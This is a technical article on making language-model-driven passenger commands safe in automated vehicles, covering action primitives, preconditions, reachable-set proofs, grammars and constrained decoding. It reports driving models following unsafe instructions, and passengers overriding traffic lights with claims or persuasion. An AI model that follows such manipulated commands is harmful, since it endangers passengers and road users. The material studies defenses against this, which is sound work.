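# Restricting language-model driving commands to a verified grammar of action primitives

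## How a spoken request reaches the vehicle, and where it can be checked

In passenger-directed driving, a passenger tells an automated vehicle what to do, and software turns the request into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many recent systems use a large language model for the first part of that job. These models are trained on very large amounts of text and generate output one word fragment (a token) at a time. They can handle phrasings that no engineer anticipated, but they occasionally produce wrong output that is as fluent as their correct output, and they are poor at modeling how a vehicle physically moves.

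Two defenses can be placed between the language model and the vehicle. The first is a grammar, a finite set of rules that fixes which strings count as commands. It limits the model to action primitives, which are commands from a fixed list that the driving software can already carry out, such as "change to the left lane". The second is a plan check, which tests each proposed maneuver against traffic rules and predicted traffic before the vehicle carries it out.

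### From sensors to steering

Driving software traditionally has three parts. Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a picture of lanes, vehicles and people. Planning determines what the ego vehicle (the automated vehicle being controlled) does next. Its layers are a route planner, which picks the roads; a behavior planner, which picks the maneuver; and a motion planner, which computes a trajectory (a path with times or speeds attached) for the next few seconds. Control then sets steering, throttle and brake many times a second to keep the vehicle on that trajectory.

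*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classical arrangement in which an instruction such as "turn left" first went to a rule-based behavior planner. The planner reconciled the instruction with traffic lights and pedestrians before the vehicle acted on it. Newer "end-to-end" systems replace the separate parts with one neural network trained on recorded driving. No component of this network is explicitly designed to reconcile the instruction with the scene, so the network has to learn to do this from its training data. The latest of these systems, vision-language-action models (VLAs), take in camera images and free text and output driving actions. Li Auto has already rolled one out to customers' cars, and NVIDIA is bringing its Alpamayo model to production in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

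The language model mostly adds tolerance for the way people talk. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) compares one passenger's spoken directions with the Google Maps prompts for the same 87 maneuvers. The passenger almost never named the road, never gave a distance, and used pointing phrases such as "right here" in nearly 44% of cases. The comparison covers only one passenger, but the contrast is plausible. Older voice interfaces sort a sentence into one of a fixed set of intents and then extract parameters such as a speed or a destination, so they work badly when the speaker gives none.

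Suppose the ego vehicle is stuck behind a slow truck and the passenger says, "I'm late, get past this thing." The request doesn't specify a maneuver, a lane or a time. "This thing" is presumably the truck, and "I'm late" is a reason rather than an order. A human driver would probably take the request to mean "overtake when you can". Software has to translate it into something much more definite, whose form varies a good deal between systems.

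### Four forms of output

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) sorts earlier work by what the language model produces. Excluding systems in which the model only tunes settings or describes traffic, the output takes one of four forms: control signals, trajectories, programs or named maneuvers.

Control signals are numbers for steering, throttle and brake. For the truck request, they might be a few degrees of left steer and some extra throttle. Those numbers don't show that an overtake has begun, so a check at this point has very little information to use.

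A trajectory gives a check more to inspect, because software can compare it with the map and the predicted paths of other vehicles. SimLingo (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a VLA, predicts one set of future positions a quarter of a second apart, which fixes the speed, and another set a meter apart, which fixes the path. Two feedback controllers convert these positions into acceleration and steering. In *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026) fed passenger-style instructions to a model that outputs ten steps of speed and curvature. Their safeguard is a line in the prompt that tells the model to put the passenger's instruction first "unless it is unsafe", so the model that needs guarding also judges what is unsafe. In some of the recorded scenes, the model placed points of the trajectory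 outside the scene, though more often without an instruction than with one.

Programs are the most expressive form. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the language model receives the request and a short text description of the traffic, and breaks the request into a sequence drawn from five behaviors: keep lane, change left, change right, accelerate and brake. It then writes a script that calls a separate motion planner for each behavior and sets the conditions for switching between them, such as a gap growing beyond 20 meters. In their example, "I feel unsafe" becomes a left lane change, then acceleration, then lane keeping, which is also roughly what the truck request would need. After that single call to the model, conventional code drives the vehicle. Liu and colleagues do not use the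 model for low-level control because a text description loses the fine geometry of the road and a language model responds too slowly for a loop that must react to traffic continuously.

Named maneuvers are the narrowest form. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues describe DriveMLM, a 2023 system that outputs only behaviors such as "keep lane" and "slow down", which a conventional planner then executes. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further and reduces every request to one of three commands: drive faster, drive more carefully, or stop. The system reads its interpretation back to the passenger and waits for confirmation. Engineers can examine all three commands exhaustively before any vehicle goes on the road. But the commands are too limited for the running example, where the nearest one, "drive faster", would leave the truck in the way.

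### What happens without a separate check

Renz and colleagues tested how closely SimLingo's predicted motion matches its instructions, using a procedure they call Action Dreaming. The model receives an instruction and predicts a trajectory, but no vehicle drives it. The instructions include changing speed, changing lanes and driving at objects. SimLingo succeeded on about 73% of them, and in most of the published examples it followed the instruction even when a competent driver would do the opposite, for example when told to accelerate at a red light.

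This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. The test ran with the "Dreamer flag" on, a setting in which the model is supposed to follow any instruction. With the flag off, SimLingo is trained to reject unsafe instructions. The result therefore shows that the model can turn both dangerous and ordinary instructions into motion, and that only its learned rejection stops it from acting on the dangerous ones.

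Xie and colleagues tested how well that habit holds up when the vehicle does drive, using the CARLA simulator. On 150 routes they issued an instruction that was unsafe at the moment a hazard appeared, such as to stay in lane and hold 8 meters per second no matter what. SimLingo completed 36.7% of the routes without an infraction, compared with roughly two thirds on the standard version of the benchmark, and had 66 collisions. Adding a tag to the prompt that puts instruction-following first lowered that share to 12.7% and raised collisions to 166. A tag that puts safety first barely helped, with 38.0% of routes completed without an infraction and 60 collisions. Their own model, SafeDriveVLA, has to classify each instruction as one to follow, follow cautiously or override before it produces any motion. It completed 67.3% of the routes without an infraction and had 38 collisions.

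A model can also have few collisions because it fails to follow instructions. On empty roads with every light green, SimLingo completed none of the lane changes that Xie and colleagues requested in words. Some of its safe runs may therefore reflect an inability to carry out the request rather than good judgment.

The same difficulty affects a smaller test by You, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Language2Drive*. They gave driving models six requests that conflict with safety, law or physical possibility: two to park in an occupied bay, and one each to overtake at once when that is unsafe, to follow another vehicle at less than a second's distance, to exceed the permitted speed, and to cut in dangerously. Two of the six called for a refusal, two for a safe fallback and two for a restricted version of the request. The counts for the six main systems, each out of six, were:

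| System | Passed the safety check | Did the prohibited thing | Gave the right response in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OneVL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of 36 runs, 7 passed the safety check and 3 produced a fully correct response. All three were refusals; none of the 24 runs that required a fallback or a restricted alternative succeeded. The systems carried out the prohibited request in only 3 runs but failed the safety check in 29, so most of the safety failures here came from bad driving while handling the request, not from complying with it. SimLingo carried out none of the six requests and failed the safety check on every one.

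The six cases show that these failures occur, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how often. You and colleagues ran each system with a single random seed and included no harmless requests for comparison, so a vehicle that hardly moves can look prudent. LMDrive, the best performer in the table, scored 0.27 out of 1 for timely progress on ordinary routes, compared with 0.77 for SimLingo. Sampling error is also large. A system that did the prohibited thing 39% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through six independent trials without doing it.

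Slow trucks also appear in the benchmark's main tasks, which pair opposite but feasible instructions in the same scene. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 overtook a truck after being told "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck", and its text output described a completed pass. In another scene with a slow vehicle, it passed or followed as instructed.

### Where the two defenses sit

When a passenger says "I'm late, get past this thing", speech recognition turns the sound into text, and the language model receives that text with a description of the scene. The first check happens while the model is generating its answer. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that could not lead to a valid command. A command is valid if the grammar accepts it, whether or not it is what the passenger meant. The output might be "change to the left lane". Before running that primitive, the driving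 software tests its preconditions, which are facts about the vehicle and its surroundings that must hold first, such as there being a left lane.

The second defense comes before motion planning and control. In Lin and colleagues' system, the language model supplies a ranked list of actions, each pairing a speed action with a lane action. Software translates each pair into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens, and adds the traffic rules in the same notation. It then computes the reachable set, all the states the vehicle could get to within its physical limits, and discards any pair that leaves no state both lawful and clear of predicted traffic. The first pair that passes goes to the controller or the motion planner. If none passes, or the model responds too late, the vehicle runs a fail-safe maneuver, usually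 braking to a stop. Several earlier systems in Lin and colleagues' survey had some kind of safety check, but the survey lists none of them as formally correct.

The grammar constrains the wording of a command without any information about the road, and the plan check then evaluates the plan against the road but has no access to what the passenger said. End-to-end networks had absorbed the work of the old behavior planner, and these two checks restore it as separate steps that can be inspected.

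### The safety argument

Engineers in safety-critical fields write safety cases: structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) builds one for SimLingo. Its goals include accepting safe instructions as well as rejecting dangerous ones, since a vehicle that rejects everything never reaches its destination. A safety case for the two defenses together would rest on six premises:

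1. Each primitive is harmless when its conditions hold.
2. Only valid commands reach the driving software.
3. The valid command is what the passenger meant.
4. The formulas capture the traffic rules.
5. The plan check foresees what will happen.
6. The vehicle should carry out any request that passes all of this.

Therefore, no request produces unsafe driving.

For the passenger behind the truck, the first premise is that a left lane change does no harm if the lane exists and has room. The second is that the model cannot send the driving software a string outside the grammar, such as an order to disregard the lane markings. The third is that "get past this thing" meant a lane change. The fourth is that the formula forbids overtaking on this stretch of road if the law does, and the fifth is that the oncoming van will be where it was predicted to be. The sixth is that, given a lawful and collision-free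 gap, the vehicle should overtake because a passenger in a hurry told it to.

The argument depends on all six premises. If any were false, the conclusion would be unsupported, though not every drive would be dangerous. Each premise therefore has to be checked against the evidence, starting with the primitives.

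## Action primitives and the conditions attached to them

The first premise of the safety argument is that each primitive is harmless when its conditions hold. Whether this is true depends on what a system treats as a primitive and how its designers arrived at the conditions, and systems differ widely on both.

A complete action primitive has four parts. Its name identifies the behavior, its parameters specify the details, its preconditions are tests that must pass before it starts, and its end condition determines when it ends. For the passenger stuck behind the truck, the name might be "change lane" and the parameter "left". The preconditions would be that a left lane exists and has a long enough gap. The primitive would end once the car is in that lane and aligned with it.

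Designers often leave out part of a primitive's definition. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had general-purpose AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a cone course in a parking lot, with a safety driver ready to brake. The main command takes a direction, a steering amount, a speed between 0.5 and 3.5 meters per second, and a duration between 5 and 60 seconds. If the duration runs out before the next command arrives, the car brakes. So the command has a name, bounded parameters and a sensible end condition, but no precondition about the surroundings. "Left, at 2 meters per second, for ten seconds" is valid whether the car has open asphalt or a row of cones on its left. One attempt out of eleven, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached the finish. None of the others got past the halfway point, though the low speed limit kept the consequences of these failures small.

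The Corolla's software usually replaces an out-of-bounds value with the nearest permitted one, and rejects a command only if the speed is too high. Ramabadran and colleagues chose this approach after trying a version that rejected every infeasible command. The models kept generating new values that were also rejected, and each attempt took a full turn of reasoning while the car rolled on or stood still. The trade-off looks worse in a passenger car, because a silent correction leaves passengers believing that the car is doing what they asked.

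The idea of a fixed set of maneuvers predates language models. Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Motion Planner for Autonomous Vehicles*, credit the "maneuver automaton" to a 2005 paper by Frazzoli, Dahleh and Feron. Each node in this diagram is a maneuver the vehicle can execute, and an arrow from one node to another means the vehicle can perform the second right after the first. A helicopter's maneuvers might include hovering, landing, or something more aggressive such as a loop. A planner can then search short sequences of maneuvers instead of every possible steering input.

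The arrows matter as much as the maneuvers because they show which maneuvers can follow which. An arrow from "turn left" to "go straight" means that the vehicle can start going straight from wherever the left turn may end. Researchers' later command languages for passengers keep the maneuvers but mostly drop the arrows, so the driving software must handle commands in any order.

### What one valid command can do

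A command list's danger depends less on its length than on the worst outcome that one valid command can produce if the language model issues it at the worst moment. Fifty kinds of lane change can be safer than a single command that makes the car ignore traffic lights. Judged by their worst outcomes, commands fall into five kinds.

Maneuver commands, like those in DriveMLM, are the least risky action primitives because a conventional planner still computes the trajectory and accounts for other traffic. A badly timed command can start an overtake just before a junction, but the planner can still brake.

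In Liu and colleagues' system, scripts choose the planner, which gives the scripts more control. If a script waits for a 20-meter gap that never opens, the car keeps using the planner for its current behavior, even if that planner no longer suits the road.

A parameter setting persists after the request that prompted it. For example, a following distance shortened to pass one truck quickly applies to every later vehicle until someone changes it back. Some parameters also define the limits that a safety check uses, so changing them can loosen the check.

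An override command changes the vehicle's model of the scene. After "the traffic light is broken, ignore it", the planner no longer treats the red light as a constraint, and neither does any later check that relies on the same model. A wrong override can therefore disable checks that a wrong maneuver would still have to pass.

When a language model composes a program, there is no fixed worst case, because the model can combine functions in ways that nobody listed. *LaMPilot* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of this approach. It uses a library of Python functions that return the state of the ego vehicle, detect lanes and other vehicles, plan routes, and control the car. The language model writes a program based on the library's documentation, a text description of the traffic, and the passenger's instruction.

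Ma and colleagues' published example answers the instruction to go around the car in front using the right lane. The program confirms that there is a right lane and a car ahead, loops until a function called `is_safe_enter` returns true, and then changes lane. A second loop sets the target speed to 1.5 times that of the other car until the ego vehicle has passed. Each line is reasonable on its own, but the program limits neither the target speed nor the time spent waiting to change lane. Both cars in the example are traveling at 31.1 meters per second, so the target comes to about 168 kilometers per hour. The car might never reach that speed, because Ma and colleagues built safety limits into the control functions as a second safeguard.

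The second line of defense did not stop every crash in the simulator. Given only the documentation, GPT-4 completed 72.4% of the tasks and collided in 4.1% of them. Adding three example programs to the prompt raised completion to 84.7% and cut collisions to 1.0%. Human feedback on practice tasks brought completion to 92.7%, with collisions at 0.9%. Cars driven by two conventional rules that ignored the instructions never collided, but they completed only 15% and 20% of the tasks. The models are three years old, and current ones would presumably write better programs, but the set of programs they are allowed to write would be just as large.

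A real command list usually mixes several of these kinds. Seegert, Moller and Betz (2026), in *Modular Autonomy with Conversational Interaction*, sort passengers' requests into five categories. The last column of this table matches them to the kinds above:

| Category | Purpose | Example request | Kind of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn the vehicle's status | "When do we arrive at the destination?" | None, since no driving action follows |
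| Mission control | Set a destination, start or stop the drive | "Start driving autonomously." | Choosing a maneuver, at the scale of the trip |
| Configuration | Change lasting preferences | "Keep more distance to the car in front." | Setting a parameter |
| Cooperation | Request a local maneuver | "Overtake the car in front of me on the highway." | Choosing a maneuver |
| Intervention | Correct an error in perception or planning | "The traffic light is green." | Override command |

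The request about the truck belongs under Cooperation. The categories group commands by the passenger's purpose, which helps with translation but makes safety preconditions harder to assign. Intervention also contains "Emergency, stop now", so it holds both what is normally the safest command in the system and what may be the most dangerous. An engineer deciding where to put the strictest preconditions would have to split that category.

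### Verified against a list

Papers on driving commands use "verified" and "validated" to mean three different things. The command may be on an approved list with its parameters in bounds, its hand-written preconditions may currently hold, or someone may have proved mathematically that the vehicle, as modeled, stays within known limits. Only the proof comes close to what the first premise requires, and it is the rarest of the three.

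Seegert and colleagues use an approved list of actions. Their language model turns speech into a short structured command with a category, an action and any parameters. For example, a request for a top speed of 90 kilometers per hour becomes the category "configuration", the action "set parameter", the name "max_vel" and the value 90. Separate software then looks up the command in a mapping to operations in Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. Depending on the command, it publishes a message, calls a service or changes a setting. Engineers write every entry in this mapping by hand, and the software runs only the listed actions with parameters inside their bounds.

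Checking each command against the list of permitted primitives and values blocks invented commands and absurd values, which is useful when a language model writes the commands. The check does not consider road conditions. For Cooperation requests, Autoware adds a second safeguard by running its own safety checks before it acts. An Intervention, however, corrects the information those checks would use, so they may not catch a mistaken one.

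In simulation, the system ran a fixed scenario 30 times. The simulated passenger started the drive, overrode a red light by saying that it was green, asked for the speed, changed the route at a junction, lowered the speed limit and ended the drive. The system completed 29 runs, and the other failed because of a server error at the language-model provider. This is good evidence that the system can turn spoken commands into driving. The scenario contained no command that the list was supposed to block, so the runs provide little evidence about whether the list blocks such commands.

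### Verified by hand-written preconditions

Song, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Autoware.Flex*, go further and make each command depend on the state of the vehicle. Their system also runs on Autoware, whose modules (perception, planning and so on) consist of small programs called nodes, each with adjustable parameters. A passenger's instruction passes through these steps:

1. A language model decides whether the remark concerns driving at all. If it does, the model retrieves similar cases from a small knowledge base and writes an "AutoIR" program, which it got right for 87% of a 200-item test set.
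2. The AutoIR program has five fields: the module to change, the node within it, the parameter, the new value, and a timer. One example selects the planning module, its path-planning node and the parameter "use_opposite_lane", and sets it to false.
3. The software uses these fields to look up a rule in a tree. If no rule matches, it ignores the instruction.
4. A matching rule lists conditions on three things: whether the vehicle is moving or stopped, its speed, and what it has detected. The software compares them with the current state, over and over, for up to 10 seconds. If they never all hold in that time, it drops the instruction.
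5. The first time they do all hold, the software saves the old value of the parameter and writes the new one.
6. When the rule's timer expires, the software restores the old value.

Song and colleagues derived the rules in a simulator by writing AutoIR programs, checking them by hand, running them in typical driving situations and recording the vehicle's status. One example is a rule against changing lanes above 70 kilometers per hour. They also set the timers by hand, using conservative values.

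In this design, an instruction that nobody anticipated has no effect, so gaps in the rule base reduce usefulness before they reduce safety. The timer also undoes every parameter change, so a forgotten change can't last for the rest of the trip.

They tested two scenarios in simulation, with three wordings of each instruction, and three more in a parking lot with a real vehicle:

| Setting | Instruction | Change | Conditions in the rule |
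|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | "The traffic light seems broken, ignore it." | Switch off use of the traffic-light classifier | Stopped; traffic light detected |
| Simulator | "I want you drive on the leftmost lane." | Prefer the left lane | Driving below 5 m/s; no obstacle detected |
| Parking lot | "Keep a larger distance from him" | Set the stopping margin to 3 meters | Driving below 5 m/s; obstacle detected |
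| Parking lot | "Use the opposite lane to avoid it." | Allow use of the opposite lane | Driving below 5 m/s; obstacle detected |
| Parking lot | "Stop for a longer time" | Lengthen the stop | Stopped; obstacle detected |

The vehicle carried out all nine instructions. It drove through the junction where ordinary Autoware waited at the red light indefinitely, kept to the left lane until the timer expired, stopped about three meters from a pedestrian instead of one meter, and went around a traffic cone. The system was meant to accept all nine. Song and colleagues write that it can block a lane change at high speed, but they report no trial in which it blocked anything, so the half of the mechanism that matters most for safety has no published test.

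The conditions are weak. The rule for the broken traffic light requires the car to be standing still with a traffic light in view, which is true of any car waiting at a working red light. The rule for the opposite lane requires a low speed and a detected obstacle. The cone counts as an obstacle, and no condition covers oncoming traffic. In the parking-lot test, the rule relied on the passenger's confidence that the opposite lane was clear. Autoware's planner might well react to an oncoming car, but the safety would then come from the planner rather than the precondition.

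The rule used in the same test applies to a vehicle that is driving, but in the published account the car was standing in front of the cone when the instruction arrived. Either "driving" covers a brief stop, or the printed rule differs slightly from the one that ran. Such a discrepancy is easy to spot when each rule has three conditions, but a rule base large enough for city traffic would be much harder to review.

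For the passenger behind the truck, the rules would instead be too strict. The lane rule requires a speed below 5 meters per second (18 kilometers per hour) and no detected obstacle. On an open road the car is going too fast, and the truck is an obstacle. The software would test the conditions for ten seconds and then drop the request, which is safe but leaves the passenger behind the truck.

### The time between the check and the action

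The software tests a precondition before the action, so the condition may change while the action is under way. Autoware.Flex stops testing the conditions once they are met, and the new setting then stays in force until the timer expires, whether or not they still hold. For example, if a rule requires "no obstacle detected" and an obstacle appears two seconds after the test, the setting remains in force.

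Because commands do not take effect immediately, a condition that held when it was checked may no longer hold when the vehicle acts. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *μDrive*, measured this delay for a rule language that they added to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Most commands took effect within about a tenth of a second, but lane changes took 0.97 seconds on average because Apollo had to compute a new route first. If a car approaching in the left lane is 8 meters per second faster than the ego vehicle, it closes almost 8 meters in that time, so a gap that was barely sufficient at the check is too small when the lane change begins.

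The passenger's observation is even older. Suppose the passenger sees an empty opposite lane and says, "Use the opposite lane." Seegert and colleagues measured an average translation time of 1.7 seconds for their system. If the car is then going too fast for the rule, Autoware.Flex keeps testing the conditions while the car slows down. If they are first met eight seconds later, the software acts on an observation about ten seconds old. Repeated testing makes the system more helpful, since a request doesn't fail just because it came a moment early, but the scene that justified the permission may have changed by the time the car acts on it.

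A similar problem arises if the timer runs out while the car is halfway around the cone. The software then withdraws permission to use the opposite lane, and the planner has to finish a maneuver that its settings no longer allow. Song and colleagues do not describe what happens in this case.

One way to handle a condition that may fail while a primitive runs is to keep testing it and to define in advance what the car does if it fails. For a lane change, the car could return to the old lane if the condition fails during the first part of the maneuver and complete the change if it fails later. Another way is to make the precondition cover everything that could happen before the action ends, so that one test is enough. This is much more demanding and requires a model of how the vehicle moves.

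### Preconditions written by the passenger

μDrive differs from Autoware.Flex in who writes the conditions. No language model is involved; users write the rules themselves, usually before the trip. A rule has a name, a trigger (an event that activates it), optional conditions, one or more actions and an optional "until" event that ends it. Users can also issue any action directly while the car is driving.

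One published μDrive example covers a motorway in Madeira where drivers may exceed the normal limit by 10 kilometers per hour in good weather. The μDrive rule is triggered when the car enters a motorway, and it raises the maximum speed by 10 if there is no rain, fog or snow. It ends when the car leaves the motorway. But μDrive checks the conditions only when the trigger occurs, so the car keeps the higher limit if rain starts halfway along the motorway.

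Under its published semantics, μDrive does not activate a new rule that would change a parameter an active rule already controls, even if the new rule is more cautious. A second rule that lowers the limit when rain starts would therefore fail. The user would need either a rule that explicitly clears the first or a direct command, which overrides and deactivates any rule that conflicts with it.

Besides changing lanes, parking and adjusting distances, μDrive users can switch off compliance with traffic signs, slowing for obstacles, and the check on planned trajectories. They can also set the speed and acceleration ranges used in that check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that exempting the car from signs may be dangerous in general, but suggest that it could help in an emergency. They describe no developer-written precondition that a user's rule must satisfy. A condition in μDrive therefore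 specifies when the user wants an action to happen, but does not ensure that the action is safe at that time.

The same freedom can make a car safer. Wang and colleagues took ten simulated scenarios in which Apollo usually broke Chinese traffic law, for example by entering a junction on red or failing to yield on a left turn. Apollo complied in 0% to 40% of runs, depending on the scenario. With μDrive rules and direct commands, it complied in every run. One rule made the car approach intersections at no more than 15 kilometers per hour, and some interventions depended on a person noticing congestion that Apollo could not detect. However, the researchers wrote the interventions after seeing how Apollo had failed, so the result shows how much control the language gives a well-informed user, not what ordinary passengers would write. A passenger in a hurry could also use the same commands.

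### Verified by proof

In its strongest sense, "verified" means proved, without relying on judgment about which conditions sound sensible. In *Formal Verification of Maneuver Automata for Parameterized Motion Primitives*, Heß, Althoff and Sattel proved limits on where a car can be during a maneuver, for every permitted value of the parameters.

A real car never starts exactly where a plan assumes, its sensors are noisy, and outside forces push it off course. The proof therefore follows sets of states instead of a single trajectory. Let x be the state of the car, including its position relative to the planned path, its heading and its speed, and let u stand for the noise and disturbances. The car's motion obeys an equation ẋ = f(x, u). If the car starts somewhere in a set X₀, and u stays within a set U, the reachable set at time t is

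R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, and u(s) ∈ U for all s from 0 to t }.

Software generally can't compute this set exactly, so it computes a slightly larger one that is certain to contain it. If the larger set stays clear of an obstacle, so does the car. Because of the extra margin, the method will sometimes reject a safe maneuver.

The same sets determine which maneuvers can follow one another. Maneuver j may follow maneuver i only if every state in which i can end is a permitted starting state for j:

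Rᵢ(end) ⊆ Rⱼ(start).

This gives the arrows of the maneuver automaton a precise meaning. It also closes part of the gap between check and action, because the test before maneuver i accounts for every effect that noise and disturbance, within the assumed bounds, can have on the car before j begins.

Heß and colleagues applied the method to steering at about 60 kilometers per hour. During each maneuver, the planned speed and path curvature each change at a constant rate. They divided the possible curvatures into right, straight and left ranges. A maneuver starts in one range and ends in the same range or another, which gives nine maneuvers, such as "from left to straight". The parameters can take any value within the ranges, so nine computations cover infinitely many paths.

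To find start sets that fit together, the algorithm begins with a guess, computes the reachable sets, and checks whether each end set lies inside the next start set. If one does not, it enlarges the start set and computes again. This process is not guaranteed to finish. For the nine maneuvers, it finished after one pass and proved that all the desired connections were valid. In simulation, the planner then combined maneuvers to steer around an obstacle on a curved road.

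The result covers the car's deviation from its planned path. It does not establish that the path is empty. For that, the system has to predict where other road users could be and compare those areas with the stored sets during the drive, so the guarantee against collision is only as good as the prediction. The guarantee about the car's own motion has assumptions too:

- The car behaves like a "bicycle model", which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one.
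- The sideways force on each tire grows in proportion to its slip angle. Real tires stop behaving this way as they approach a skid.
- Noise and disturbances stay within the assumed bounds, and the steering controller works as modeled.
- The car begins inside the starting set, with a planned speed within 0.2 meters per second of 16.7.

The most restrictive condition in practice is the speed band, which runs from about 59 to 61 kilometers per hour. A car held at 40 kilometers per hour behind a truck is outside it, and none of the nine maneuvers includes braking to a stop or starting from a standstill. Engineers could add more speed ranges, each with its own computation, but Heß and colleagues kept the number small partly so that a person could read the resulting diagram.

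A proof can also fail because the software that computes it is wrong, for example through rounding errors. Rizaldi and colleagues dealt with this by building a maneuver automaton in Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Their deliberately simple automaton has three one-second maneuvers (straight, left and right) at about 20 meters per second. To pass an obstacle on a two-lane road in the test scenario, the planner found the sequence left, right, straight, right, straight. With the arithmetic and logic checked, a plan's correctness depends only on whether the models of the vehicle and its surroundings are valid.

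A proof assistant cannot establish whether a real car fits its model, so this has to be tested. In *Ensuring Drivability of Planned Motions Using Formal Methods*, Schürmann, Heß and colleagues (2017) combine reachable sets with conformance testing, which compares the simple model with a more detailed one or with a real vehicle. The differences show how much uncertainty the proof has to include. More uncertainty makes the reachable sets larger, which rules out more maneuvers. A guarantee that covers worn tires and wet roads therefore permits fewer maneuvers than one that assumes a dry test track.

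On this evidence, the first premise is true of a few proven maneuvers under stated assumptions, but unproven for the commands passengers can actually give. Commands from Seegert and colleagues' list and from Song and colleagues' rules go to Autoware's ordinary planner, and neither approach has a proof of what the car then does. Lin and colleagues instead compute reachable sets during the drive for twelve pairs of speed and lane actions, so they don't have to prove everything in advance.

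Neither approach can handle override commands. A reachable set can show where a car may be in three seconds, but not whether a traffic light is broken or a police officer is waving the car through. To include such commands and still satisfy the premise, designers would need preconditions that check the passenger's claim against independent evidence. The rule for the broken traffic light in Autoware.Flex has no such precondition.

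## What a grammar guarantees about a command

The second premise of the safety argument is that only valid commands reach the driving software. Engineers can come closer to guaranteeing this than any of the other five premises, because it concerns the text of a command rather than conditions on the road. The guarantee's usefulness depends on which commands the designers allow and what happens to a request that matches none of them.

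A formal grammar has terminals, which are the symbols that appear in finished commands, and nonterminals, which are placeholders. Its rules state what may replace each placeholder, and one placeholder serves as the starting point. A string is valid if someone can start there and reach the string by applying rules until no placeholder is left. Here is a toy grammar for driving commands, with terminals in quotation marks and a vertical bar between alternatives:

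```
command → lane | speed | halt
lane    → side "-LANE"
side    → "LEFT" | "RIGHT"
speed   → "SPEED " number
number  → "30" | "50" | "80"
halt    → "STOP"
```

The grammar accepts "SPEED 50" because `command` can become `speed`, `speed` can become "SPEED " followed by `number`, and `number` can become "50". It rejects "SPEED 168" because no rule turns `number` into "168".

Only six strings are valid, so engineers can test every one. Adding just one rule, `command → command " THEN " command`, would make the number infinite. Designers often want such a rule because passengers ask for sequences ("get past the truck, then take the exit"), but with it engineers can no longer test every command.

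The guarantee holds whatever the passenger says. A passenger who pleads, lies or claims to be a police officer may well persuade the language model, but no rule in the grammar produces "IGNORE LIGHT", so the driving software never receives that command. This protection is lost if a designer adds an override command, such as "The traffic light is green" in Seegert and colleagues' list.

### Checking the finished output

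The simplest way to enforce a grammar is to let the model generate any text and then run a parser, a program that tries to derive the text from the grammar's rules. If it fails, the system rejects the output. The system can then drop the request or prompt the model again.

In *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*, Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026) built a system of this kind for robots. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to turn an instruction into a list of actions with named roles. For example, "Take the book to the couch" would become the action "Bringing", with the book as its theme and the couch as its goal. The model writes freely, and software then replaces synonyms with standard names and checks each action and role against a list of what the robot can do. If the output fails the check, the software tries to discard only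 the invalid parts. If that fails, it sends the model an error message and requests a new answer, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt fails, the system returns an empty list of commands.

The data came from a corpus of 656 robot instructions with 16 kinds of action, of which Huo and colleagues held back 66 for testing. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| System | Exactly matched the reference | Valid but different | No valid command |
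|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, untrained for the task | 0 | 2 | 64 |
| Language model, trained | 24 | 25 | 17 |
| Grammar alone | 14 | 33 | 19 |
| Trained model plus grammar and re-prompting | 32 | 18 | 16 |

Adding the grammar to the trained model produced eight more exact matches but only one more valid output, although the re-prompting is meant to make outputs valid. Most of the gain in exact matches presumably came from the standardized names. Eighteen of the 50 valid outputs still differed from the reference, which no parser can detect.

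A robot arm given an empty command list stands still, but a car at 80 kilometers per hour keeps doing what it was doing. That is appropriate after an unintelligible remark but not after a garbled "stop". The reason for the failure is also unclear from an empty list. All 16 failed test items had a correct command that the system didn't find, and a log would show the same empty list for a request the system should refuse.

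Discarding the parts of a command that don't fit the grammar is riskier in a car than on a workbench. If a passenger says "overtake once the bus has gone" and the grammar has no role for the bus, the software could keep "overtake" and drop the condition.

### Blocking invalid tokens during generation

Constrained decoding prevents an invalid string from forming in the first place. At each step the model assigns a probability p(v | y) to every token v, given the text y so far. Let A(y) be the set of tokens that can still lead to a valid command. The software gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

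q(v | y) = p(v | y) / Σ p(w | y), summing over all w in A(y), if v is in A(y)

q(v | y) = 0 otherwise.

In practice, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) describes, the software adds minus infinity to the raw scores of the forbidden tokens before turning scores into probabilities, which gives those tokens zero probability. Programmers call this masking. In the toy grammar, once the model has written "SPEED ", the mask leaves only tokens that can begin "30", "50" or "80".

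A(y) is hard to compute because a model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's terminals. One token may contain half of "RIGHT", and another may span "RIGHT" and "-LANE". *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) describes a precomputed table that lists, for every token and every point inside a half-finished terminal, which sequences of terminals could result. Looking up the answer during generation takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. Some earlier tools needed more than a second per token, and others needed more than half an hour of preparation for each grammar. A carmaker with one fixed grammar could accept the long preparation because it happens only once, but a delay of a second per token would be too slow for driving.

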